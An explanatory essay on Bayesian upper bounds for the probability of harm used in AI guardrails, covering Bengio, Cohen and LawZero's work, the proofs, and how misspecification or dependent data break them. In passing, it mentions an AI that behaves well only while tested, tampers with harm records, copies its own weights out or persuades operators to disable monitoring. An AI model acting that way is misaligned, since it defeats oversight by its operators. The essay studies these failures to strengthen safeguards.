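# Bayesian harm bounds when the model is wrong, the data are dependent or the request is new

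## How a Bayesian harm bound works and what it assumes

A Bayesian harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that an action proposed by an AI system will cause harm. The calculation starts from many candidate theories of how the world works, weights each by how well it explains past data, and searches for a high harm probability among those that remain plausible. Software that screens the AI's actions can then block any action whose limit exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; published in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) proves bounds of this kind. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, describes plans in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) for a predictor that would block other AI systems' actions when it judges that they may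 cause harm.

### What a guardrail does

A guardrail is a check that runs before an action or answer goes out, and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents built on language models. At every step of a task, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, the history so far and the agent's proposed next action, and it returns one of three verdicts (pass, hold or block) before anything runs. The history matters because an action that looks harmless by itself can complete a harmful sequence. The guardrail checks actions before they run because some calls to outside tools are irreversible. Ray (2026) starts from this point in *What Can Be Enforced?*, which analyzes what such checks can guarantee.

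Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues for checking AI systems at run time because the tests developers already run before release are only spot checks. These tests can reveal problems, but passing them does little to show that a system is safe. Conditions in deployment may differ, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and a capable AI may recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Nobody can test every possible pair of request and answer, but a run-time check has the much smaller job of judging the one action being considered.

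A guardrail can judge an answer by how much it would raise the risk of harm, rather than by the absolute probability of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes withholding an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with staying silent. Under either rule, the guardrail needs a number for the risk, and the bound is used to choose that number.

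### Why an upper bound and not a best estimate

In Bayesian terms, the best estimate of the probability of harm is an average over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the case for averaging. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and only one of them predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training may settle on either one and then predict with full confidence, whereas an average that weights them equally gives a 50% probability of harm.

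Averaging predictions across theories can dilute a correct warning so much that a guardrail allows a harmful action. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold allows the action. If the tenth member is right, that action has a 60% chance of causing harm.

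Taking the highest figure on the committee removes this risk. The committee includes the correct member, so the highest figure is at least as high as the correct one, even if we don't know who is right. The average is still better for estimating how often harm would follow across many cases like this one, if the committee's weights are sound. But a guardrail that must not miss the dangerous case should use the maximum.

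The drawback is that a single theory that exaggerates harm can block everything. Theories are not equally plausible, however, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory's harm prediction by how well the theory has fit the data.

The approach is part of an older and wider programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the Bayesian version, the weighted theories are the world model, a yes-or-no variable for harm is the specification, and the comparison of the bound with the threshold is the verifier.

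### The terms, with one example

In this example, an agent clears old files off a company's servers, and harm means deleting a file that somebody still needs.

A *theory* is a candidate model of the world that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Suppose that under theory A one deletion in a hundred is harmful, and under theory B one in ten is. The *hypothesis class* is the set of theories given nonzero weight, in this example A and B.

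The *prior* is the weight each theory has before any data are seen, for example one half each for two theories. The more ambitious proposals use a very large class of theories and a prior that favours simpler ones. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a theory's prior weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down.

The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability of the observed data if that theory is true. If the first 20 deletions are all harmless, the likelihood is $0.99^{20}$, about 0.82, under A and $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, under B.

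The *posterior* is the weight after seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that the weights sum to one. A now has 87% of the weight and B has 13%, so the best estimate of harm for the next deletion is about 2.2%.

Data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution. Rolls of the same die are i.i.d., but an agent's deletions are not if it works through the safest folders first.

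The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-likelihood per observation that a theory loses against the true one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^*\,\|\,\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\tau^*}\left(\log\frac{P_{\tau^*}(Z)}{P_\tau(Z)}\right)$$

Here $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $\tau$ is the rival, and $Z$ is an observation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If B is true, A loses about 0.14 nats per deletion.

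*Realizability* is the assumption that the hypothesis class includes the true theory (the process that generates the data and the harm) and gives it positive prior weight. In the example, this holds if the true rate is exactly 1% or exactly 10%. *Misspecification* means that this assumption fails. If the true rate is 3%, both theories are wrong, and more data won't add the right one to the class.

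### The bound for i.i.d. data

Bengio and colleagues' simplest result has two parts, one about theories and one about harm. Both assume that the hypothesis class is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. They also assume that the theories are distinct as probability distributions over observations, that the data are i.i.d. from the true theory, and that the true theory has positive prior weight.

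Under these conditions, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate. The true theory therefore has the highest posterior weight from some number of observations $N$ onward. This is Proposition 3.1 in the paper, where it is called true theory dominance.

The statement about harm, Proposition 3.3, builds on it. Write $D$ for the data so far and $x$ for the context, which includes the proposed action. For each theory, multiply its posterior weight by the probability of harm it gives for this action, and pick the theory with the largest product:

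$$\tilde\tau\in\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

Call $\tilde\tau$ the cautious theory. It is plausible enough and alarming enough to come out on top. From $N$ observations onward,

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D)$$

so the harm probability under the cautious theory is at least the true one. The guardrail compares the right-hand side with its threshold. It never has to know which theory is true.

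In the file example after 20 harmless deletions, the product is 0.87 × 0.01 = 0.0087 for A and 0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 for B. B is the cautious theory because its product is larger, even though its posterior is much smaller, so the bound is 10%, compared with a best estimate of 2.2%. If further deletions are also harmless, A's product exceeds B's after the 25th. A then becomes the cautious theory, and the bound drops to 1%.

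The only requirement on harm is that it be a yes-or-no event to which every theory gives a probability. In the paper's illustration, an observation consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. A theory predicts the next state, and a separate rule gives the chance that this state counts as harmful. The data may record harm directly, or the system may infer it without ever observing it.

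### Why the bound holds

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues take from a theorem J. L. Doob published in 1949, is the main part of the proof. Suppose the true theory is drawn at random from the prior and then generates endless i.i.d. data. The posterior weight of any given theory is a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next observation equals its value now. If an observer could expect the weight to rise, it should already be higher. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. The limit has to be 1 for the true theory and 0 for the others because infinite data identify the true theory. The long-run frequency of every event settles at the probability the true theory assigns to it, and any two distinct theories assign different probabilities to at least one event. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full argument, including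 a technical point about measurability, which is the hard part.

Doob's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1 *under the prior*, so convergence can fail for a set of theories whose total prior weight is zero. Miller repeats the standard objection that the theorem still applies when the entire prior is on a single theory, even though the posterior then goes wrong for every other possible truth. The second step of the proof closes this gap for a countable class. A set with total prior weight zero cannot contain a theory with positive weight, so if the true theory has positive weight, it is not among the exceptions and the posterior converges to it.

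This step uses realizability, and it is also why the class has to be countable. If the candidates were all the harm rates between 0 and 1 under a smooth prior, each rate would have weight zero and the step would prove nothing about any one of them. Other theorems cover such classes under further conditions.

Because the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, there is a number $N$ beyond which it stays above one half. The other theories together then hold less than one half, so none of them can have as high a posterior.

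The last step is two inequalities. Abbreviate the posterior weight of a theory as $w(\tau)$ and its harm probability for the action at hand as $h(\tau)$. After $N$ observations,

$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality holds because no theory has more posterior weight than the true one. The right inequality holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product of all theories, including the true one. Dividing both ends by $w(\tau^*)$, which is positive, gives $h(\tilde\tau)\ge h(\tau^*)$.

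The number $N$ depends only on the posterior, so the same $N$ serves for every action and every context. This is a strength of the result, but the same algebra can also make the bound overcautious. If an action is perfectly safe under the true theory, that theory's product is zero, and any surviving theory that gives the action some chance of harm has a larger product, however little posterior weight it has left. The bound can therefore stay high for harmless actions long after the posterior has almost settled on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues put this overcaution first on their list of open problems.

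### The missing sample size

The proof shows that $N$ exists but gives no way to compute it. $N$ depends on which theory is true, which nobody knows, and on which data happen to be observed. Before $N$, the inequality may hold or fail.

The file example shows how it can fail. Suppose B is true, so one deletion in ten does damage. There is a 7% chance that the first 25 deletions are all harmless. In that case, the guardrail has switched to A and reports a limit of 1% for an action whose true risk is 10%. The theorem's assumptions all hold, but the run has not reached $N$, and the operator could not tell this from the guardrail's display.

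KL divergence determines how fast such errors fade. With each observation, the log of the posterior odds between the true theory and a rival grows, on average, by the rival's KL divergence. At 0.14 nats per deletion, 50 deletions typically bring the odds in favour of B to more than a thousand to one. If the two theories disagree only about files on backup drives, which make up one deletion in 10,000, the average gain per deletion is 10,000 times smaller, and reaching the same odds typically takes 500,000 deletions. Harm often lies in rare situations like this, where the "sufficiently large" number of observations in the theorem may be very large. Bengio and colleagues point out that rates of convergence follow from extra assumptions, such as a common limit on how much the log-likelihood ratios vary across theories. Their proposition doesn't make these assumptions, so it gives no rate.

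### Three ways the assumptions can fail

The true theory may be missing from the hypothesis class. The step that closed the gap in Doob's theorem then fails, because it requires the true theory to have positive prior weight. Newer work has not removed this problem. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior rather than the real world, and they acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken when the model is misspecified, there is too little data or the prior is bad.

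The data may be dependent or shifting, because an agent that learns while it acts chooses its own next observations and the world changes around it. Bengio and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic, and the 2024 paper contains a second bound that drops it but has a stated probability delta of failing.

The request may also come from a part of the input space that past data did not cover. If the agent has never touched a backup drive, two theories can agree on every observation it could have made so far and still disagree about what happens when it deletes a file there. The two theories give the same distribution over past observations, so they don't meet the proof's requirement that theories be distinct.

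## The view that a broad enough prior is sufficient

A Bayesian harm bound can fail because the true theory is missing from the hypothesis class. Bengio, Cohen and LawZero's remedy is to keep the Bayesian calculation but choose a class so wide that it should contain the process generating the data. The proofs need the class to be countable, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that this is hardly a restriction in theory. The set of all computer programs is countable, and a prior proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$ gives each program some weight.

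A wide class of theories also helps with dependent data. A program can describe a whole history, including one in which the world changes halfway through or the agent's choices determine what it sees next, so changing data need no separate assumption. Adding wrong theories can make a guardrail that uses the highest plausible estimate block too much, but it cannot make the guardrail miss a danger that the true theory predicts, as long as the true theory stays among the plausible ones. That condition still needs to be proved.

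### Why the true theory keeps some weight

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove this without assuming i.i.d. data. A theory now assigns a probability to every finite sequence of observations by multiplying the probabilities it gives each observation given the earlier ones. Bayes' rule works as before. The posterior weight of theory $\tau$ after $t$ observations is $w_t(\tau)$, and the prior weight of the true theory, which must be positive, is $P(\tau^*)$.

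With dependent data, the posterior need not settle on the true theory. The proof shows only that the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall very far, and it does so by following the inverse weight $W_t = 1/w_t(\tau^*)$, which is large when the true theory looks implausible. When the next observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{t+1}=W_t\cdot\frac{\sum_\tau w_t(\tau)\,P_\tau(z\mid z_{1:t})}{P_{\tau^*}(z\mid z_{1:t})}$$

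The numerator is the average prediction of all the theories, and the denominator is the true theory's prediction. To find the expected value of $W_{t+1}$, multiply each possible outcome by its true probability and add up. The true probability cancels the denominator, which leaves $W_t$ times a sum of average predictions. Those are probabilities, so they add up to at most 1, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left(W_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t}\right)\le W_t$$

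A quantity that never rises in expectation is a supermartingale. This is Lemma 4.1.

We can check this with the file example, where 1% of deletions are harmful under theory A and 10% under theory B. Suppose B is true. Its prior weight is one half, so its inverse weight starts at 2. A harmless deletion raises the inverse weight to 2.1, and a harmful one lowers it to 1.1. Its expected value after one deletion is therefore 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 2, the same as its starting value.

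By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at $W_0$ has a probability of at most $W_0/\lambda$ of *ever* reaching a level $\lambda$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If holding a share never makes money on average, its price has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying by a hundred, because otherwise a buyer who planned to sell at that point would expect a profit.

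Here $W_0 = 1/P(\tau^*)$. Choosing $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ makes the probability of reaching it at most $\delta$, and turning the fractions back over gives Proposition 4.2:

$$\Pr\left(w_t(\tau^*)\ge\delta\,P(\tau^*)\ \text{for all } t\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. The failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire run, however long it lasts, so a guardrail that makes a million checks doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among them. The lower bound can't be raised in general, because the 2024 paper includes an example in which the true theory's posterior weight stays about this low.

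### From the floor to a bound on harm

A first bound follows at once. The true theory's weight times its harm probability cannot exceed the largest such product in the class. Dividing by the floor gives Proposition 4.3:

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\le\sup_\tau\frac{w_t(\tau)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

This view is correct, but the resulting bound is often useless. After 20 harmless deletions, the largest product in the file example is about 0.013. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the divisor is 0.025, so the bound is 52%, even though neither theory puts the risk above 10%. With a smaller prior weight, the bound quickly passes 100%.

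Bengio and colleagues therefore use the floor to decide which theories count. They rank the theories by posterior weight, highest first. A theory belongs to the *cautious set* if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total held by itself and all the theories ranked above it. That total is never more than 1, so every theory with posterior weight of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory's floor lies above $\alpha$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is in the set at every moment (Proposition 4.4). The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one. With $C_t^\alpha$ for the cautious set, Proposition 4.5 reads

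$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\le\max_{\tau\in C_t^\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all times $t$ and all contexts $x$ together. The contexts cost nothing extra because membership of the set depends on the data alone. Once the true theory is in the set, its harm estimate for any action is among those the guardrail compares.

This fixes the i.i.d. bound's failure in the file example, where 25 harmless deletions in a row brought the limit down to 1% although B was true. With $\delta$ = 0.05 and $\alpha$ = 0.02, B still has 8% of the posterior after those 25 deletions, so it stays in the cautious set and the limit stays at 10%. Starting from the prior, it takes 41 harmless deletions in a row to remove B from the set, which has a probability of about 1.3% when B is true. The drawback is some extra caution if A is true, since the limit then also stays at 10% for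 longer than it needs to.

The theories also don't have to be distinguishable. Suppose harm means the loss of a file somebody needs under one theory, and the *log* recording such a loss under another. While the log works properly, the two theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The i.i.d. theorem excludes such pairs. The cautious set can hold both if $\alpha$ is small enough, and the guardrail then uses the higher of the two harm estimates. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI could use this to avoid the first instance of tampering with the record, provided tampering is harm under the true theory.

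The cautious set comes from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues on a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never resets, so it cannot start again after a mistake. Its theories are candidate policies for the demonstrator. The program forms the same kind of set and gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the program uses the remainder as its probability of asking the human what to do. Theorem 2 of that work shows that the true policy stays in the set throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/P(\tau^*)$, which is the same guarantee as Proposition 4.4.

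### The price of breadth

The guarantee requires $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory, and widening the class of theories lowers that weight. Suppose the weight is $2^{-100}$, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, $\alpha$ must be below about 7.9 × 10⁻³³.

A cut-off that low can let in up to about 10³² theories. The theory at rank $n$ has $n-1$ theories above it, each with at least as much weight, so the total in its test is at least $n$ times its own weight, and it can pass only if $n\le 1/\alpha$. Under a program-length prior, a weight of $2^{-100}$ belongs to a program of roughly 100 bits, about a dozen characters of plain text. A theory of how people use files, let alone of how an economy works, would need a far longer program.

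The limit of 10³² is a worst case, reached only if the posterior is spread almost evenly over that many theories. Cohen and colleagues argue that data can shrink the problem quickly. They suggest observing the demonstrator for a while before relying on the bound, then treating the posterior as the new prior. If, at each step, about half of the remaining weight is on theories that give high probability to the wrong outcome, the true theory's weight nearly doubles. Ninety such steps would raise it from $2^{-100}$ to about $2^{-10}$. Then $\alpha$ could be just under 10⁻⁵, and the set could hold at most about 100,000 theories.

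They also describe how this fails if many theories of similar weight nearly always agree with the truth, but one goes wrong at the first step, another at the second, and so on. Each observation then rules out only one theory, so the weight of the truth barely rises.

Their toy experiment did much better than their theory guarantees. The imitator chose restaurant features for three demanding clients of a travel agency, with about half a million candidate policies and $\alpha$ = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the human about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Their general theorem limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities. If all policies start with equal weight, that limit is about 10⁵⁰ here, which is uninformative because the sum can't exceed the number of steps. The true policy was in the class by construction, so the experiment is evidence about how much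 querying a small $\alpha$ requires, not about whether a wide class will contain the truth.

A second difficulty is that nobody knows $P(\tau^*)$, because an operator would have to know which theory is true to look it up in the prior. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $P(\tau^*)$, but concede that they have no general guidance on how to estimate it. Under a program-length prior, $P(\tau^*)$ also depends on the programming language, which changes the relative lengths of programs. They see no clear criteria for choosing a language.

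The condition may be better read as a limit on which truths the guarantee covers. An operator picks an $\alpha$ that the hardware can handle, and the guarantee then covers only truths with prior weight above $\alpha/\delta$. With $\alpha$ = 10⁻⁹ and $\delta$ = 0.01, the weight must be above 10⁻⁷. If a program's weight is exactly $2^{-\text{length}}$, the guarantee covers programs of up to 23 bits. Longer programs also have positive weight, so realizability still holds if one of them is the truth, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

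The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the imitation paper in 2021, drew a long argument about this dependence. One commenter worried about theories that predict correctly until an important moment and then go wrong, as might happen if a program simulates an agent that is scheming to mislead. If each such theory goes wrong at a different moment, the imitator has to ask the human every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to $1/P(\tau^*)$. A guardrail would similarly raise a false alarm at each of those moments, and perhaps block an action needlessly.

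The paper's author agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but thought it unrealistic, because ordinary observations would eliminate most wrong theories early and in bulk. The number of questions needed after that would depend on how much weight the deceptive theories had compared with the truth. The commenter replied that if theories are a trillion bits long, it would be unsurprising for a deceptive theory and the right one to differ by 100 bits in length, and a factor of $2^{100}$ in the number of questions would make the method unworkable. The author expected the difference to favour the truth, because a deceptive theory has to compute the correct prediction and also determine when to depart from it. The commenter answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, as when a short program generates a long one and then runs it. Neither offered a proof, and the ratio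 of the deceptive theories' weight to the truth's may affect the number of questions more than anything in the theorems.

### What the 2026 paper assumes

A guardrail for general use must judge actions of almost any kind, so its hypothesis class has to cover almost everything. Bengio and colleagues aim for this breadth in their 2026 paper, which describes a predictor that receives a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor might assign 5% to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training target is a Bayesian posterior over an enormous collection of such statements.

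The theories here are causal models, which are programs that specify, for any statement, which other facts and chance events determine whether it is true. Every causal model has positive prior weight, and shorter ones have more. Requirement 3.11 is that at least one of them is correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it yields the true distribution of the world. This condition is called realizability, and the paper does not prove it.

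The 2026 paper argues that a broad enough prior is sufficient. Its causal models can use natural language, mathematics and code of unlimited length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any procedure that a person could do by following definite steps, so every known scientific model could be written in this form. A single causal model can also contain both physics and chemistry, so different sciences need not compete to be the one true theory.

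How the designers prepare the data also makes the assumption easier to satisfy. They record most text as a report that a certain source made a certain claim, and state as fact only things like direct measurements and proven results. No consistent theory could have produced a dataset that listed both a claim and its denial as facts, but a consistent theory can easily explain why one source made the claim and another denied it.

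### What Theorem 5.26 bounds

LawZero gives an example of how the 2026 guardrail works. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The system then uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the user receives that number. The estimate is 30%, so the system withholds the answer.

An untrustworthy predictor could defeat this check by reporting low risks whenever it mattered. Theorem 5.26 concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. They sort predictors into bands according to their training loss, and prove that at every training step

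$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when training starts from random settings. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. The proof applies both limits to each band and adds up the results. If at most one predictor in a billion in each band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

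The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 critical exchanges each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers the number only as an illustration. It argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither quantity can be computed directly. Researchers could refute a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

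The 2024 bound limits a different quantity, the true harm probability of a particular action, and its chance of failure comes from the possibility that the data are misleading. In Theorem 5.26 the data are fixed, and the chance of failure comes from the random starting point of the training run and the noise in its updates. The theorem also takes its measure of harm from the posterior. The 2024 result assumes an exact posterior and addresses how far that posterior can differ from the world, whereas Theorem 5.26 addresses how far a trained network can differ from the posterior. A network could therefore pass the 2026 test perfectly and still repeat every mistake in the posterior.

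Suppose the data contain nothing about backup drives, and the posterior gives a deletion there a 1% chance of harm when the true chance is 60%. A predictor that reports 1% is accurate by the 2026 standard, which counts the resulting deletions as low-risk. The 2026 paper states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. LawZero's announcement likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from the argument, and a missing theory can cause such mistakes.

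Even an exact posterior would not make the deployment safe by itself. Bengio and colleagues add a separate condition, guardrail adequacy, which requires a guardrail running on the exact posterior to keep the total added risk of the whole deployment within the permitted amount. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this. If every released answer raises the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and the increases add up, 100 answers raise them by almost 10, which turns a risk of one in a million into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would converge to the posterior and Theorem 5.26 would become unnecessary, but guardrail adequacy would still be needed.

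### Being expressible and being probable

The Church–Turing argument does not show that Requirement 3.11 is met. The thesis is about procedures that people could follow, and it doesn't imply that the process generating the world's events is computable. Known scientific models are also approximations, and the requirement is for a correct model. If the true rate of harmful deletions is an arbitrary real number, almost certainly no program prints all of its digits. Programs can approximate it as closely as anyone likes, but Proposition 4.2 applies only if the true theory itself has positive weight.

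Cohen and colleagues write that realizability is infeasible in many realistic settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They hope that a good approximation is enough. They find it plausible that if the best available policy rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator rarely causes it too, but they leave the proof to others.

Suppose, though, that a correct program does exist. The Church–Turing thesis puts no limit on its length, and under a program-length prior each extra bit halves its weight. There is still a good argument for a broad prior if the aim is to predict well on average. The averaged prediction of all theories gives the data at least $P(\tau^*)$ times the probability that the true theory gives them, so its total excess loss, over any amount of data, is at most $\ln(1/P(\tau^*))$ nats. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, this bound is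 69 nats. For a true theory that takes a million bits to write down, it is about 693,000 nats, which is less than a thousandth of a nat per observation over a billion observations.

A broad prior makes harm harder to bound with the cautious set, because $\alpha$ has to shrink in proportion to the prior weight itself and not its logarithm. The 2024 guardrail from Bengio and colleagues has this problem because it takes the maximum over that set. Their 2026 guardrail uses the averaged probability, so a smaller weight adds only logarithmically to its total loss, but a correct warning from one theory can again disappear in the average. Even a small total loss can fall on the few occasions when an action is dangerous.

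Broader classes are harder to compute with, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over all programs. Cohen and colleagues point out that a time limit on the programs makes their imitator computable, and they mention a version restricted to programs that run in linear time. But any such restriction may again exclude the true theory. The 2026 design keeps the full class and trains a network to approximate the posterior, so the breadth is a property of the exact posterior, which the network may never match.

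### A predictor inside the world it models

The computer that runs the guardrail is part of the world, so a complete theory of the world would have to cover that computer and the calculation it is doing. A short program might describe the laws that govern everything, but working out what those laws predict would mean simulating the same computer that is running the simulation. This is one of the problems of *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the environment they reason about. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it makes modelling harder.

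The problem hardly arises for imitation, because the imitator can be larger than the person it models. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* also gives an answer for the general case. As long as nothing breaks through the walls of the computer, a theory that covers only the world outside and assumes the walls hold predicts the observations just as well as a theory that also covers the computer. A Bayesian can therefore treat the theory that leaves out the computer as the true one.

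That works for a guardrail on a file-clearing agent, but less well for some of the harms LawZero most wants to prevent. The 2026 paper's examples include an AI system that copies its own weights to an outside server or persuades its operators to disable monitoring. A theory that assumes the computer is isolated cannot predict how likely an action is to end that isolation. The theory could include the first breach as an event and model nothing after it, but predicting the breach would still require modelling at least part of the machine and its defences.

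The predictor's answers can also affect what they predict, since a published forecast of a bank run can cause one. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating each released answer as an intervention, a value set from outside, and having the predictor estimate what would follow from it. This keeps the posterior well defined, but the software that decides what to release must still look for an answer that stays correct after people have seen it. There may be several such answers or none, and they want explicit, audited rules for choosing. The method deals with the effects of answers, but it doesn't make a model of the whole world small enough to run inside that world.

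In the 2024 paper's list of open problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before a risky decision. Such bounds might not require positive prior weight on a single theory that is right about everything. The 2026 design already uses partial explanations to improve its predictions, but it still needs a correct model of the whole to meet Requirement 3.11.

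## The view that a wrong hypothesis class leaves no guarantee

Both versions of the harm bound assume realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the true theory. Critics conclude that if the true theory is missing, the guardrail's figure guarantees nothing. Statisticians have studied how posteriors behave in this case since the 1960s, and most of their findings support the critics.

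### Where the posterior goes instead

Posterior weights always sum to one, so some theories receive weight even if every theory is wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a fixed set of theories. This set may contain several theories, and the posterior weights within it need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates around the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, and worked out how fast.

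For i.i.d. data, the reason is that after $n$ observations the closest theory's log-likelihood leads a rival's by about $n$ times the difference between their divergences, so the odds in its favour grow exponentially with $n$. The full theorem also needs enough prior weight near the closest theory and a class that is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough.

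When the hypothesis class is wrong, more data makes the posterior more certain without making it right. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate, and adds that even very complex models can be misspecified.

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the problem in one sentence of their 2024 paper. If the true theory is missing, Bengio and colleagues write, the set of closest theories can take its place in the convergence result. They don't prove this, and it is a statement about weights, not about harm. Suppose there is a single closest theory $\tau^\circ$ and it does come to dominate. The algebra of the i.i.d. bound then gives

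$$P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D)\;\ge\;P(H=1\mid x,\tau^\circ,D)$$

The guardrail's figure is at least as high as the closest theory's estimate of the probability of harm. It may still be lower than the true probability, because the theory closest in KL divergence can underestimate harm.

### Closest on average, wrong about harm

Sometimes the closest theory is right about what matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of fitting a curve to noisy measurements. A statistician who wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed can still recover the right curve, because the closest theory in the class is wrong only about the noise.

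Harm is a less favourable case. Because KL divergence is an average, a theory can be very close to the truth and badly wrong about something rare. The following example is a new illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. The file-clearing agent works in ordinary folders 99.9% of the time and on backup drives 0.1% of the time. In ordinary folders the data record whether a deleted file was a duplicate, which has no bearing on harm. On backup drives they record whether the deletion did harm. The class contains two theories with equal prior weight:

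| | Share of cases | Truth | Folder theory | Backup theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary folder: file is a duplicate | 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Backup drive: deletion is harmful | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The folder theory is exactly right about folders and wrong about backups by a factor of 500. The backup theory is exactly right about backups and somewhat wrong about duplicates. Their divergences from the truth are

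$$0.001\left(0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999}\right)\approx 0.0028\ \text{nats}$$

for the folder theory and

$$0.999\left(0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\right)\approx 0.0204\ \text{nats}$$

for the backup theory. The folder theory is the closest theory, and it gains about 0.0176 nats per observation on its rival. After 1,000 observations its expected lead is 17.6 nats, or odds of about 4.5 × 10⁷ to one. Chance moves this by about 8 nats either way in a typical run.

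At those odds, both forms of the bound give a 0.1% risk for a deletion that does harm half the time. The products in the i.i.d. bound are about 0.001 for the folder theory and about 10⁻⁸ for the backup theory. The bound for dependent data leaves the backup theory out of the cautious set unless $\alpha$ is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ or lower.

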